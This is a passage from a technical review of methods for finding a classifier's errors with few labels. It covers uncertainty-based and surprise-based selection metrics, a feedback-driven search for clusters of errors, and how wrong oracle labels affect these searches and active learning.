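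Each of the five searches made 50 queries in a pool of 2,000 predictions with confidence above 65%, and the researchers repeated the comparison 1,000 times for each of three image classifiers. Bansal and Weld's greedy search and the search that took the least confident predictions found the most errors. But on two of the classifiers their ratios were close to 1, so they had mostly just chosen predictions near the 65% threshold. The bandit found fewer errors than either, unlike in Lakkaraju and colleagues' own test. One likely reason is that the budget was 2.5% of the pool, compared with 20% in that test, which left few queries after the first round through the groups.

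The paper's proposed method measures how much an image has to change before the prediction changes. It first queries the images that need the least change compared with others of similar confidence. On cats and dogs, it found four times as many errors as expected after 20 queries and more than twice as many after 50, while the other searches found about as many as expected. It still found fewer errors in total than the least-confident search.

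The ratio needs to be compared with that of a random search. The third classifier was trained on colour photographs of faces and tested on greyscale ones. It was overconfident throughout, so even random selection found nearly twice as many errors as expected.

The ratio is also very sensitive to label noise. If the model's confidence is accurate, the 50 predictions at 95% confidence contain 2.5 errors on average. With two classes, an oracle that mislabels 10% of items would report 7 errors on average, and the ratio would be 2.8 even though the model is not overconfident. At 70% confidence, the same noise raises the ratio only to 1.13. Confident errors are therefore the hardest to establish with a fallible oracle.

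### Fifteen ways of ranking inputs

Software engineers came to the same problem from program testing, where a good set of tests runs as much of the code as possible. Early methods for neural networks borrowed this idea and looked for inputs that activate as many neurons as possible. Feng, Wan and colleagues (2019) point out in *DeepGini* that about 1% of the inputs are enough to reach the maximum of one such measure, so it cannot order the rest. DeepGini instead ranks inputs by 1 − Σp², where p runs over the class probabilities. The score is 0.50 for probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5, but 0.18 for 0.9 and 0.1. With two classes, this gives the same order as least confidence. In the paper's experiments, DeepGini placed misclassified inputs earlier than the neuron-based methods did.

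The broadest recent comparison, an April 2026 study by Zhang, Wang and colleagues, covers 15 selection metrics and 13 networks. The networks classify handwritten digits, Android apps and film reviews or predict steering angles. Some pools contain only ordinary test data, while others include one of five shifts: corrupted inputs, inputs altered to fool the network, newer data, data from another source, or a different mix of classes.

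The table gives averages over the 22 classification settings and over budgets of 50, 100, 150 and 200 labels, so each metric selected 125 inputs on average.

| Metric | What it selects | Errors found | Error clusters found |
|---|---|---|---|
| DSA | inputs closest to another class, judged by internal activations | 105.1 | 10.2 |
| DeepGini | least certain predictions | 59.1 | 6.9 |
| Entropy | least certain predictions | 58.6 | 7.1 |
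| MCP | inputs near class boundaries, grouped by boundary | about 53 | 6.3 |
| Geometric diversity | the most varied set | 15.8 | 2.7 |
| Random | any input | 15.6 | 2.7 |
| PACE | representatives of each cluster | 13.1 | 2.5 |

Distance-based surprise adequacy (DSA) was in the statistically best group for finding errors in 21 of the 22 settings. It compares an input's distance from training examples of its predicted class with distances to other classes, so it needs the training data and access to the network's internals. An auditor who can see only the model's probabilities would have to use DeepGini or entropy, which still found almost four times as many errors as random selection.

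The two clustering-based metrics, MCP and PACE, performed very differently. MCP selects inputs on the boundary between two classes and uses its groups to spread the selection over different boundaries. PACE, which selects typical inputs, did slightly worse than random selection. Neither grouping inputs nor choosing a varied set raises the error density by itself.

These densities also limit the effect of difficulty-dependent noise. In all 22 settings, DeepGini found at least twice as many errors as PACE. By the earlier arithmetic, PACE could find more real errors than DeepGini under noise only if the oracle mislabelled more than half of DeepGini's list. The comparison of false-detection shares is less certain, because it depends on how the noise rates of the two lists differ.

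Some rows of the published results are inconsistent. On one pool of Android apps where the network is right 57% of the time, random selection found 11 errors among 125 inputs, when about 53 would be expected. In another row, random selection averages 0.25 errors but 4.25 clusters of errors. The large gaps between metrics recur across the datasets, so they do not depend on these rows, but small differences in the averages mean little.

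### Many errors, few faults

The metric that finds the most errors does not always find the most distinct faults. The contrast is sharpest for film reviews. For one network that classifies them as positive or negative, the lists of 125 inputs on average gave these results:

| Metric | Errors found | Error clusters found |
|---|---|---|
| DSA | 123 | 2 |
| DeepGini | 68.5 | 2 |
| DAT | 34.5 | 7.5 |
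| Random | 21.3 | 4 |

DeepGini found more than three times as many errors as random selection but only half as many clusters. DAT, which found the most clusters, selects uncertain inputs among those that resemble the training data and random ones among the rest. The difference remained with larger labeling budgets. With 500 to 1,000 labels and another network for the same reviews, DSA found an average of 610 errors in fewer than 3 clusters, while DAT found 193 in almost 17.

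This may be partly due to how the study counts clusters. Its algorithm joins errors into one cluster wherever they lie densely together, so finding more errors in the gap between two clusters can merge them. A list with many errors could therefore contain more faults than its cluster count suggests. Even so, 2 clusters among 123 errors would be a poor result for an auditor who wants to know the different ways the model fails.

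DeepGD, which Aghababaeyan and colleagues published in 2024, searches for sets of inputs that combine a high DeepGini score with high diversity. The search needs both, since diversity alone found no more clusters than random selection in the comparison of 15 metrics. This is because the model predicts most of the inputs in a diverse set correctly.

### How the answer changes with the goal and the budget

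Zhang, Wang and colleagues also tested how well the same lists could be used to estimate the model's accuracy on the whole pool. Random selection gave the most accurate estimates, off by 2.0 percentage points on average, while the estimate from DSA's lists was off by 73 points. A list of mostly errors makes the accuracy estimate too low, so an auditor who also wants to know the overall error rate needs a separate random sample.

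The other purpose was to retrain the model on the selected inputs. DSA, the best metric for finding errors, was the worst for retraining and lowered accuracy by 0.3 points on average. PACE, which found fewer errors than random selection, raised accuracy by 4.2 points. The best metric for retraining raised it by 4.4 points; it selects inputs that bring neurons into as many different ranges of activity as possible. This is direct evidence that a metric's success in active learning is a poor guide to its success in an audit, even when the inputs and the models are the same.

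The ranking for finding errors hardly changed with the budget or the type of shift. DSA came first at all four budgets, followed by DeepGini and entropy, and again in the test with 500 to 1,000 labels. The budget mattered much more for retraining. One of the diversity metrics moved from last place at 50 labels to first at 200, as its average gain rose from 0.9 to 4.8 points.

The steering networks output an angle instead of class probabilities, so DeepGini, entropy and DSA do not apply to them. For these networks, selecting the inputs that activate the most neurons found the most errors, an average of 66 compared with 38 for random selection. Neuron-based methods therefore perform poorly in classification but not in every task.

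### Ambiguity and atypicality

An input can be risky because it lies between two classes or because it resembles nothing in the training data. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Ambiguity Meets Atypicality*, combined the two in a method called DuFP, published in September 2026. It represents each input by the activations in the network's second-to-last layer and estimates how densely the training examples of each class surround it there. From these densities it calculates two scores:

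- ambiguity: the probability of the strongest competing class divided by that of the predicted class;
- atypicality: 1 divided by the density of the predicted class around the input.

DuFP takes the logarithm of both scores, rescales them to run from 0 to 1, and ranks inputs by their weighted average, usually with 80% of the weight on ambiguity. A mixture generally gave better results than either score alone.

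The comparison measured how early the errors appear in a complete ranking of the pool. The score is close to 100 minus the average position of the errors, expressed as a percentage of the pool. A random order scores about 50. A perfect order scores 100 minus half the percentage of inputs the model gets wrong, or about 90 if the model is wrong on 20% of the pool. Scores can therefore be compared within a dataset but not between datasets.

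DuFP ranked first in 14 of 18 settings and second in the other four. The settings were four image datasets and two text datasets, each in an ordinary, a corrupted and an adversarial version. In the adversarial version, the researchers had altered half of the inputs to fool the network. A selection of the results shows where the gain lies:

| Pool | Entropy | DuFP |
|---|---|---|
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10), ordinary | 77.8 | 78.8 |
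| News articles, ordinary | 85.1 | 86.3 |
| Encyclopedia entries, ordinary | 90.6 | 95.6 |
| Clothing images, adversarial | 52.0 | 66.8 |
| House numbers, adversarial | 50.3 | 65.8 |

On ordinary data, DuFP scored 1 to 5 points higher than entropy. On the adversarial clothing images and house numbers, entropy was hardly better than a random order because it misses errors that the model makes confidently. Atypicality is meant to catch these errors, although on the adversarial house numbers an old method that counts active neurons scored even higher, at 69.4.

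DuFP was the only specialised method that ranked better than the simple uncertainty measures, entropy and margin, which each had an average rank of 5.8 among the methods tested. Entropy and margin need only the model's probabilities and took less than a tenth of a second per dataset, while DuFP took from 11 seconds to 19 minutes.

Surprise scores did badly in this comparison, usually getting between 50 and 60, although DSA had come first in April. The two studies used the scores differently. Zhang, Wang and colleagues took the inputs with the highest surprise, whereas Li and colleagues chose inputs to cover the whole range of surprise values. DSA as used in April resembles DuFP's ambiguity score, since both compare how close an input is to its predicted class with how close it is to another. Neither study tested DuFP against a direct ranking by DSA.

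DuFP would still miss some of the errors Lakkaraju and colleagues had in mind. If a network represents a white dog almost exactly as it represents white cats, the dog is surrounded by training examples of cats and scores low on both ambiguity and atypicality. Nothing in the network distinguishes this error from a correct prediction. Finding it requires a label and some other description of the input, such as the shape of the nose.

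### Recognising a known group of comments

An auditor who suspects that a model fails on a certain group of inputs must then find the rest of the group. In *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Wald and colleagues (2025) studied this task using online comments from a dataset for detecting toxic language. Existing annotations defined the groups, which included comments about women, comments about Christians, and comments to which readers had reacted with "disagree". An annotator who is always right says whether each selected comment belongs to the group. A small classifier trains on these answers, with the internal activations of the language model Llama 3.1 8B as its input, and the classifier's predictions guide the next selection.

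On the "disagree" group, the researchers compared three uncertainty-based rules (least confidence, entropy and breaking ties, also called margin) with k-means clustering, a version of core-set selection, another diversity method and random selection. The uncertainty-based rules reached higher accuracy with fewer labels, both on the raw activations and on a version that a second network had broken down into sparser features. The best classifier recognised membership with 85.8% accuracy after 250 labels, 2% of those available.

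This result supports uncertainty-based selection for a narrower task than an audit. The groups were known in advance, and selection used the small classifier's uncertainty about group membership, not the audited model's uncertainty about its predictions. A comment can belong to a group without the audited model getting it wrong. The accuracy is also hard to judge without knowing the group's size. If 80% of comments lay outside the group, a classifier that always answered "no" would be right 80% of the time. The classifiers learned groups defined by subject much more easily than groups defined by readers' reactions. A few hundred labels were enough to recognise comments about women or Christians with high accuracy, probably because such comments share telltale words, while the classifiers for "disagree" and "sad" improved little with fewer than 1,000 labels.

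## A 2023 search for clusters of errors among scattered ones

An auditor who doesn't know the error clusters in advance has to find errors while working out which ones belong together. *Efficient Failure Pattern Identification of Predictive Algorithms* (Nguyen and Nguyen, 2023) presents a feedback-driven search for this task. The auditor asks for labels in batches of 25, and the search succeeds when it confirms error clusters, regardless of how many individual errors it finds.

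The experiments used an oracle that is always right. The method is still useful for thinking through the effects of wrong labels, because it uses the oracle's answers both to decide where to look next and to decide when a cluster is confirmed.

### What counts as a cluster

Nguyen and Nguyen call an error cluster a failure pattern. They link two inputs if each is among the other's k nearest neighbours in an embedding, then remove every input the model classifies correctly. Any remaining connected group with at least M members is an error cluster. The links can form a chain, so errors at opposite ends of a cluster need not be very similar.

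Suppose M is 5 and the model classifies sarcastic insults as harmless. Seven misclassified sarcastic comments that are linked together form a cluster, but three misclassified threats linked only to each other are too few, so they count as scattered errors.

The auditor chooses k and M. A larger k creates more links and merges groups, while a larger M requires more evidence. All the experiments used an M of 10, with k ranging from 7 to 24. This definition produced four clusters in one dataset, which the benchmark collection dcbench lists as a test of recognising necklaces in photographs. One cluster consisted of tilted photographs and another of photographs with dark backgrounds.

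### How an answer changes the search

The search keeps a score g for every input and converts it to a value between 0 and 1:

value = 1/(1 + e^(−g))

The value estimates the chance that the input belongs to an error cluster that the search has not yet confirmed. If g starts at 0 everywhere, every value starts at 0.5. The value does not depend on the audited model's confidence.

A Gaussian process, a probability model in which similar inputs tend to have similar scores, spreads each answer to the inputs around it. Two inputs count as similar if they lie close together in the embedding and the model predicts the same class for both, or classes whose members look alike. After each batch, the search updates the scores as follows:

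1. If the model was wrong about an input, its g becomes a fixed positive number U.
2. If the model was right, its g becomes a fixed negative number L.
3. If some of the errors now form a cluster, the g of every member becomes L, so that the search moves on.
4. Every unlabelled input gets a new g, calculated from its similarity to the labelled ones.

With scores that start at 0, the formula for the last step is

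g = kᵀK⁻¹y

where y lists the scores of the labelled inputs, k lists their similarities to the unlabelled input, and K contains their similarities to each other. With a single labelled input, g is simply the similarity times that input's score. With several, K⁻¹ stops near-copies from counting as separate evidence.

The third step suits an auditor who wants to find different clusters. It is less suitable for one who wants to find as many errors as possible, because it steers the search away from the unlabelled inputs around a confirmed cluster, which are probably errors too.

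### Choosing a varied batch

If the search took the 25 highest values, the whole batch could come from one small region. Nguyen and Nguyen therefore use a determinantal point process, a probability distribution over sets that favours sets of dissimilar items. It makes the probability of a set proportional to the determinant of a matrix, here

ϑS + (1 − ϑ)P

S contains the similarities between unlabelled inputs, reduced for inputs close to labelled ones. P is a diagonal matrix of the values from the Gaussian process. The weight ϑ ranges from 0 (all emphasis on confirming suspected clusters) to 1 (all emphasis on exploring). Finding the set with the largest determinant would take too long, so the search adds inputs one at a time, then swaps single inputs as long as this increases the determinant.

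For two inputs, the determinant is the product of the diagonal entries minus the square of the off-diagonal one. Suppose comments A and A′ both have a value of 0.9 and a similarity of 0.9, while comment B has a value of 0.5 and resembles neither. Leaving out the reduction for inputs near labelled ones, the determinants are:

| ϑ | A and A′ | A and B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | **0.81** | 0.45 |
| 0.25 | **0.80** | 0.58 |
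| 0.5 | 0.70 | **0.71** |
| 0.75 | 0.50 | **0.85** |
| 1 | 0.19 | **1.00** |

With a low ϑ, the search picks the two similar comments that are both probably errors. At 0.5 and above, it prioritizes information about B. At ϑ = 1, the oracle's answers have no influence, so the search follows a fixed list.

### Results with correct labels

Nguyen and Nguyen ran the search on 15 image datasets of about 6,000 inputs each, with model error rates from 9% to 26%. They compared five values of ϑ with uniform random selection and with BADGE and core-set, both without retraining. Their first measure, which they call sensitivity, is the share of the pool the auditor must label before the first cluster is confirmed. Lower is better, unlike in medicine, where sensitivity means the detection rate.

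The published table groups the datasets by "noise magnitude" into low, medium and high. These groups refer to signal-to-noise ratio, not the rate of label noise. The ratio is the number of errors inside clusters divided by the number outside. "Noise" here means real errors of the model that belong to no cluster, so the "low" datasets have the most scattered errors relative to clustered ones. The ratio ranges from 0.15, in a dataset where about 75 of the 572 errors belong to clusters, to 3.78, in one where about 1,230 of the 1,554 do.

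With the columns renamed, the average sensitivities are:

| Strategy | Mostly scattered ("low", ratio 0.15–0.47) | Mixed ("medium", 0.69–1.39) | Mostly clustered ("high", 1.75–3.78) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ϑ = 0 | 0.22 | **0.04** | **0.03** |
| ϑ = 0.25 | **0.16** | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| ϑ = 0.5 | 0.27 | 0.15 | 0.07 |
| ϑ = 0.75 | 0.27 | 0.17 | 0.08 |
| ϑ = 1 | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.22 |
| Uniform random | 0.48 | 0.29 | 0.22 |
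| BADGE | 0.56 | 0.35 | 0.27 |
| Core-set | 0.62 | 0.44 | 0.27 |

On the mostly clustered datasets, the search with ϑ = 0 needed about 180 labels to confirm its first cluster, while random selection needed about 1,300.

The second measure is the percentage of all clusters that the search confirms within a fixed budget:

| Strategy | Scattered, 10% budget | Mixed, 10% | Clustered, 10% | Scattered, 20% budget | Mixed, 20% | Clustered, 20% |
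|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ϑ = 0 | 10 | 24 | 38 | 29 | 31 | 38 |
| ϑ = 0.25 | 10 | 18 | 22 | 10 | 26 | 50 |
| ϑ = 0.5 | 5 | 18 | 27 | 14 | 27 | 52 |
| ϑ = 0.75 | 0 | 10 | 32 | 5 | 24 | 43 |
| ϑ = 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 15 |
| Uniform random | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 16 |
| BADGE | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 6 |
| Core-set | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 |

The search with ϑ = 1 did no better than random selection, so the method's advantage comes from using the answers. Wrong labels would damage this part of the method.

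Both measures favour searches that concentrate their labels, though. Confirming a cluster requires labelling ten linked errors, which a strategy that spreads its labels rarely does. Random selection with a 10% budget finds about 10% of the individual errors, yet it confirmed almost no clusters. Nguyen and Nguyen suspect that BADGE and core-set did badly because they are designed to improve a model's decision boundaries. Another likely reason is that both avoid inputs similar to those already chosen.

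The comparison also leaves out the simplest alternative, ranking by the model's own confidence. It therefore shows that feedback helps confirm clusters, but not whether feedback works better than uncertainty-based selection.

### Why the best weight changes

In the first table, ϑ = 0.25 is best when most errors are scattered, and ϑ = 0 is best otherwise. Label noise cannot be the reason, because there was none. Nguyen and Nguyen's explanation is that a search with ϑ = 0 can spend a long time labeling inputs around a scattered error before establishing that there is no cluster there. Giving some weight to exploration makes the search move on sooner.

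This is plausible, but the evidence comes mainly from one dataset. In three of the five mostly scattered datasets, the search with ϑ = 0 confirmed its first cluster sooner than the search with ϑ = 0.25. Its average is worse because it had to label 76% of the pool in the necklace dataset, compared with 23% for ϑ = 0.25. Without that dataset, the averages would be 0.09 for ϑ = 0 and 0.14 for ϑ = 0.25.

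With a budget of 20%, the order is even reversed. On the mostly scattered datasets, ϑ = 0 confirmed 29% of the clusters and ϑ = 0.25 only 10%. On the mostly clustered ones, ϑ = 0 confirmed 38%, and the mixtures with ϑ = 0.25 and 0.5 each confirmed about half. The search with ϑ = 0 confirmed no more clusters in any of those five datasets after the first 10% of the pool. The clusters there tend to be large, and resetting the scores of a confirmed cluster's known members lowers the values only near them, so the search may have kept finding errors in other parts of the same cluster.

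These percentages are coarse because the four datasets the paper plots contain only four to eight clusters each, so a single cluster can change a dataset's result by up to 25 points. The best ϑ seems to depend on the budget, the size of the clusters and the share of scattered errors, and 15 datasets are too few to separate these influences.

### Labels that are right by definition

The oracle in these experiments returned the dataset's own label, so it could not be wrong by the experiments' standard, although the labels themselves may be wrong. The datasets come from a benchmark in *Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022), and some of its settings were built by deliberately mislabelling between 1% and 30% of a subclass. When a model classifies the mislabelled images correctly, those correct predictions count as errors because they differ from the labels. Since the images resemble each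 other, these false errors can look like a cluster. Nguyen and Nguyen do not state whether any of their 15 datasets contain such deliberate mislabelling. The necklace dataset does not, since its setting in dcbench is outside the 1% to 30% range.

Labels that nobody corrupted on purpose can also be wrong. The benchmark takes some of its images from CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs with 40 labelled attributes. In *Consistency and Accuracy of CelebA Attribute Values*, Wu, Bezold and colleagues (2022) had two people label the attributes independently, and the two agreed at least 95% of the time on only 12 of the 40. Among 5,068 pairs of duplicate faces in the collection, 10 to 860 had contradictory labels, depending on the attribute. Hazy Research's *An Introduction to Slice Discovery with Domino* (2022) displays 155 images on which a car detector was apparently wrong, several of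 which show cars that ImageNet labels as something else. Some of the "real" errors in the 15 datasets may therefore also be false.

### What a wrong label would do to this search

Nguyen and Nguyen did not test wrong labels in the main experiments or the appendices, so the effects can only be inferred from the method's rules. The calculations below assume two classes and 10% uniform label noise.

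The method gives a false error the same score U as a real one, so an isolated false error affects the search in the same way as a scattered real error. If an auditor used the oracle to label the whole necklace dataset, wrong labels would hide about 57 of the 572 real errors and create about 552 false ones. The share of reported errors that belong to a real cluster would fall from 13% to 6%. In the dataset with the highest signal-to-noise ratio, the ratio would fall from 3.78 to about 1.5. The results for datasets with mostly scattered errors are therefore indirect evidence of how false errors might slow the search. They can't replace a direct test, because wrong labels also hide members of real clusters and because a scattered real error is still worth reporting.

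A single wrong answer can change the values around it a great deal. The paper does not give numbers for U and L, so suppose they are +3 and −3. An unlabelled comment has a similarity of 0.8 to a comment that the model classified correctly. If the oracle is right, the unlabelled comment's g becomes 0.8 × (−3) = −2.4 and its value falls from 0.5 to about 0.08. If the oracle is wrong, g becomes +2.4 and the value rises to about 0.92. (A small correction in the paper for the remaining uncertainty would make these 0.09 and 0.91.)

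A similarity of 0.8 is high for these datasets. With the paper's recommended settings and about 6,000 inputs, two inputs at half the typical distance have a similarity of only about 0.11, even when the model predicts the same class for both. The wrong answer would raise the value to just 0.58. But at ϑ = 0 only the order of the values matters. If all other inputs are at 0.5 or below, 0.58 is enough for the search to choose its next batch there, and it could use all 25 labels near a false error before it updates again.

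The search tends to correct for false errors because it goes on to label their neighbours. If a comment is equally similar to one false error and one confirmed correct prediction, the two cancel out and its value returns to 0.5. A hidden error instead steers the search away from its neighbours. When the oracle mislabels the first member of a cluster that the search reaches, the values of the other members fall to 0.08 instead of rising to 0.92, so the search doesn't collect the answers that would have exposed the mistake. The main protection against this is to give some weight to exploration. A higher ϑ makes the search depend less on wrong answers, but also less on the right ones that gave it its advantage.

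Correct answers do not always undo the effect of a wrong one, because the Gaussian process fits every answer exactly. Suppose comments B, A and X lie at equal distances along a line, with a similarity of 0.9 between neighbours and 0.66 between B and X. The model is right about all three, but the oracle reports an error for A, which raises the value of X to 0.94. The oracle then correctly confirms the prediction for B, which raises the value of X further, to more than 0.99. This happens because the fitted g climbs steeply from B to A to match both answers, and the process extends that climb to X.

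### What a wrong label would do to the confirmation

The rule that confirms clusters is fragile in a different way at every value of ϑ. As in the earlier example of clusters with three errors, one wrong label can leave a cluster short of M. If M is 5, the auditor confirms a cluster of exactly five members only about 59% of the time (0.9⁵). With the experiments' M of 10, the auditor confirms a cluster of ten about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰) and a cluster of twelve about 89% of the time.

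Even a larger cluster can go unconfirmed if the hidden error connects its parts. Suppose two groups of nine errors are linked only through a nineteenth. If a wrong label from the oracle hides that error, neither group reaches the required ten and the auditor confirms nothing. Conversely, a false error can join two unrelated groups.

An auditor could lower M to lose fewer real clusters, but then false errors form clusters more easily. Take a group of ten linked comments that the model classifies correctly, and assume that any false errors among them are linked too:

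| M | A real cluster of five is confirmed | Ten correct predictions produce a false cluster |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 59% | 0.2% |
| 3 | 99% | 7% |

In a pool with hundreds of such groups, a 7% chance for each would produce dozens of false clusters. A feedback-driven search would also find more of them than these odds suggest, because once it finds the first false errors in a group, it keeps labelling nearby examples.

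### Later methods that allow for wrong answers

No later study appears to have repeated this experiment with wrong labels. Zhang and colleagues also assumed that the labels were correct when they searched for known groups of comments. Several newer methods contain parts that could make such a search more robust to wrong labels.

The simplest is a noise term. *ProEval* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) uses a Gaussian process to look for failures of generative models, and adds a noise variance to each diagonal entry of K so that the process no longer has to fit every answer exactly. It estimates the variance from earlier evaluations of other models. In the example with three comments, a variance of 1 would limit the value of X to 0.79 after the wrong answer, and the correct answer for B would then lower it to 0.66, as it should. But the variance is the same for every input, so answers about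 hard items would still count as much as answers about easy ones.

A search can also estimate the noise rate as it goes. Patron, Leiber and Puolamäki (2026), in *Bayesian Active Clustering with Oracle Noise*, developed a method that groups inputs by asking an oracle whether two of them belong together. Wrong answers can spread here too: if the oracle wrongly joins A to B, everything already joined to B comes with it. The method treats the oracle's error rate ε as unknown and gives each possible grouping the likelihood

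ε^m (1 − ε)^(n − m)

where n is the number of answers and m the number that contradict the grouping. An answer that conflicts with many others can therefore end up among the m contradicted ones. With error rates of up to 20%, the method had the best average rank on 16 datasets. It recovers groups of similar inputs rather than groups of errors, so the result doesn't show that the same approach would work in an audit.

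Patron and colleagues also point out that people may make more mistakes on ambiguous pairs, although their method assumes a single error rate. Their formula for the information gained when the rate differs between pairs shows why the most uncertain pair may not be the best one to ask about. A pair with a 50% chance of belonging together yields 0.53 bits if the oracle is wrong 10% of the time. A pair with a 20% chance yields 0.60 bits if the oracle is wrong only 2% of the time. By the same reasoning, it would be better to choose inputs that the oracle can label reliably, even where the model is less likely to be wrong.

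Another approach is to keep wrong answers out. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *ProbeLLM*, search for recurring failures of language models with test questions that a second model writes. They warn that ambiguous questions and incorrect reference answers can pass for failures of the tested model, so they use only questions with verifiable answers and let the second model check them with web searches and code. This matters all the more because the search is feedback-driven. Each recorded failure raises the failure count of every earlier question on the path that led to it, so one incorrect reference answer would make the whole path look more promising. (The paper also uses "noise" for failures that fit no cluster, so the word invites the same misreading as in Nguyen and Nguyen's table.)

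The closest experiment with deliberately wrong human labels comes from software testing. *Isolating Noisy Labelled Test Cases in Human-in-the-Loop Oracle Learning* (2025) examines a tool that learns from a person's answers how to judge whether a program's output is correct. A second procedure looks for wrong answers by checking which answers disagree with what the tool has learned. It identified wrong answers with more than 67% accuracy for most programs, but accuracy fell as the share of wrong answers grew, because the tool had learned from those answers too.

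## A 2026 test of uncertainty sampling under two kinds of label noise

*Hard Cases, Bad Labels* (John Myron Uy, 2026) directly compares uncertainty-based selection with random selection when some labels are wrong. It tests both under uniform noise and under noise that falls mainly on hard items. The setting is active learning, so the paper measures the accuracy of the trained model.

Uy wanted to know why hard items might spoil uncertainty sampling, as active-learning researchers call uncertainty-based selection. There are two hypotheses:

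- Exposure: uncertainty sampling collects more wrong labels, because it keeps asking about items that the oracle finds hard.
- Location: a wrong label near the model's decision boundary, where the prediction switches from one class to the other, does more harm than a wrong label elsewhere.

The difference affects which labels to check first when only a few can be checked. Correcting any ten wrong labels helps about equally if only exposure matters, but if location matters too, the labels nearest the boundary should be checked first.

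### The design

Uy used three public datasets, each with two classes:

| Dataset | Task | Items | Measurements per item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast Cancer Wisconsin | benign or malignant tumour | 569 | 30 |
| Banknote Authentication | genuine or forged banknote | 1,372 | 4 |
| MAGIC Gamma Telescope | gamma ray or background | 19,020 | 10 |

The model is logistic regression, which multiplies each measurement by a weight, adds up the results and turns the sum into a probability. Its decision boundary is therefore flat (a straight line if there are two measurements). Uncertainty sampling picks the items with the smallest margin between the two class probabilities. Because there are only two classes, least confidence and entropy would pick the same items.

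Each run begins with 20 correct labels and continues to a budget of 120. The average noise rate takes nine values from 0 to 0.30. Both strategies use the same 100 random seeds, which lets Uy compare them in pairs. At every budget, Uy retunes the model's regularization, a penalty that keeps the weights small, because the best strength changes as labels accumulate. The tuning uses only the labels collected so far. Including the control described below, the experiment has 12,800 runs with about 21 measurements each, roughly one for every five labels.

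Uy's main score is the average balanced accuracy over all budgets from 20 to 120, computed as the normalized area under the curve of balanced accuracy against budget. Balanced accuracy is the mean of the accuracies on the two classes. In MAGIC, 65% of the items are gamma rays, so a model that always answered "gamma ray" would have 65% accuracy but only 50% balanced accuracy.

### Noise that depends on difficulty

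Under Uy's difficulty-dependent noise, the chance of a wrong label for item x is

η(x) = η̄ + λ(d(x) − d̄)

where η̄ is the average noise rate, d(x) is the item's difficulty on a scale from 0 to 1, d̄ is the pool's mean difficulty, and λ sets how strongly noise follows difficulty. Items are harder the closer they lie to the boundary of a random forest, a model that combines the votes of many decision trees. Uy judged each item with a forest that had not trained on it.

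In the pool from the earlier example, with d̄ = 0.25, η̄ = 0.10 and λ = 0.36, the extremes are:

- easiest item (d = 0): 0.10 + 0.36 × (0 − 0.25) = 0.01
- hardest item (d = 1): 0.10 + 0.36 × (1 − 0.25) = 0.37

The hardest items are therefore 37 times as likely to get a wrong label as the easiest. Because the formula is linear, the noise rate among the items a strategy picks depends only on their mean difficulty, which is why the list with a mean difficulty of 0.75 had a noise rate of 28% in that example.

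Uy's rule is a narrow case of what Diochnos lists as Massart noise, in which the mislabelling rate may differ from item to item but always stays below one half. That limit keeps the correct class in the majority everywhere. Suppose 90% of items with certain measurements are malignant and the oracle mislabels 37% of them, whichever class they belong to. The share labelled malignant is then 0.9 × 0.63 + 0.1 × 0.37, or about 60%. A flexible model with unlimited labels would still put the boundary in the right place. But with only 120 labels, 60% is much harder to tell from 50% than 90% is.

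### What noise did to the advantage

With correct labels, uncertainty sampling beat random selection on all three datasets. Its balanced accuracy, averaged over the budgets, was 1.09 to 1.77 percentage points higher. On a test set with classes of equal size, this means 11 to 18 fewer mistakes per 1,000 items.

Even this modest gain may not extend to data with many more measurements per item. *Margin-based sampling in high dimensions* (2022) examines logistic regression on 15 datasets with more than 100 measurements per item. The researchers imitated noise-free labels by removing every training item that a linear model fitted to the full data misclassified. Margin sampling could still do worse than random selection with small labeling budgets.

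Both kinds of noise had the same average rate in the pool. Difficulty-dependent noise reduced uncertainty sampling's advantage more than uniform noise did at six of the eight nonzero noise rates on Breast Cancer, but at none of the eight on Banknote or MAGIC. The Breast Cancer result fits the idea that wrong labels on hard items do extra damage, but six results from one dataset are much weaker evidence than results from six datasets would be. The 100 seeds don't strengthen it, because they only vary the random choices within the same data.

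Uy suggests that the difference between datasets may come from the shape of the data, the path each strategy takes through it, or a mismatch between the random forest and the logistic regression. A forest can draw a jagged boundary where logistic regression has to draw a flat one. Items close to the flat boundary may then be far from the jagged one, so uncertainty sampling selects items that are easy for the simulated oracle. The experiment doesn't show which explanation is right.

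Averaged over the budgets, uncertainty sampling stayed ahead of random selection on every dataset up to a noise rate of 0.30, under both kinds of noise. The experiment did not reach a rate at which random selection overtakes it, if there is one. Two features of the design make this result look more reassuring than it is. First, an average over all budgets can be positive even if random selection leads at some of them. Second, the 20 correct labels at the start lower the overall share of wrong labels. At a noise rate of 30%, random selection has about 6 wrong labels among its first 40, or 15%, and about 30 among its first 120, or 25%. A project that starts without trusted labels would have about 30% wrong labels throughout.

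### Equal numbers of wrong labels

Uy added a control to separate the effect of where wrong labels fall from the effect of how many are collected. The control runs uncertainty sampling under uniform noise, at a rate set so that the final share of wrong labels matches, on average, the share collected under difficulty-dependent noise. For example, if uncertainty sampling collects 28% wrong labels under difficulty-dependent noise when the pool's average is 10%, the control uses uniform noise of 28%.

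Under the location hypothesis, the model should do worse when the wrong labels fall on the hardest items. After correcting for the number of tests, Uy found no case of this on any dataset. Two results on MAGIC remained significant in the opposite direction, with wrong labels doing more harm when they were spread evenly.

This is less strange than it sounds. When logistic regression learns from an item with measurements x, label y (0 or 1) and predicted probability p, the label pushes the weights by an amount proportional to

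(y − p)x

Changing y from 1 to 0 changes this push by x, whatever the value of p. If there is a single measurement and the boundary lies at zero, a wrong label on an item at 3 disturbs that measurement's weight 15 times as much as a wrong label on an item at 0.2. Wrong labels far from the boundary can therefore do more damage. Uy did not test this explanation, and it leaves out how the disturbance affects later queries.

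Other experiments also found that wrong labels did the most harm far from the boundary, though under quite different conditions. In *Robustness to Label Noise Depends on the Shape of the Noise Distribution*, Oyen, Hengartner and colleagues (2022) trained small neural networks on artificial data with up to ten classes and compared several ways of placing the wrong labels. The most harmful was to take the items that most clearly belonged to their class and always give them the most likely wrong label. This lowered accuracy markedly even when only 10% or 20% of the labels were wrong. *BadLabel* (2023) makes a similar point with a toy example, in which wrong labels near the boundary may shift it, while a cluster of them far away can lead the model to draw a false new boundary.

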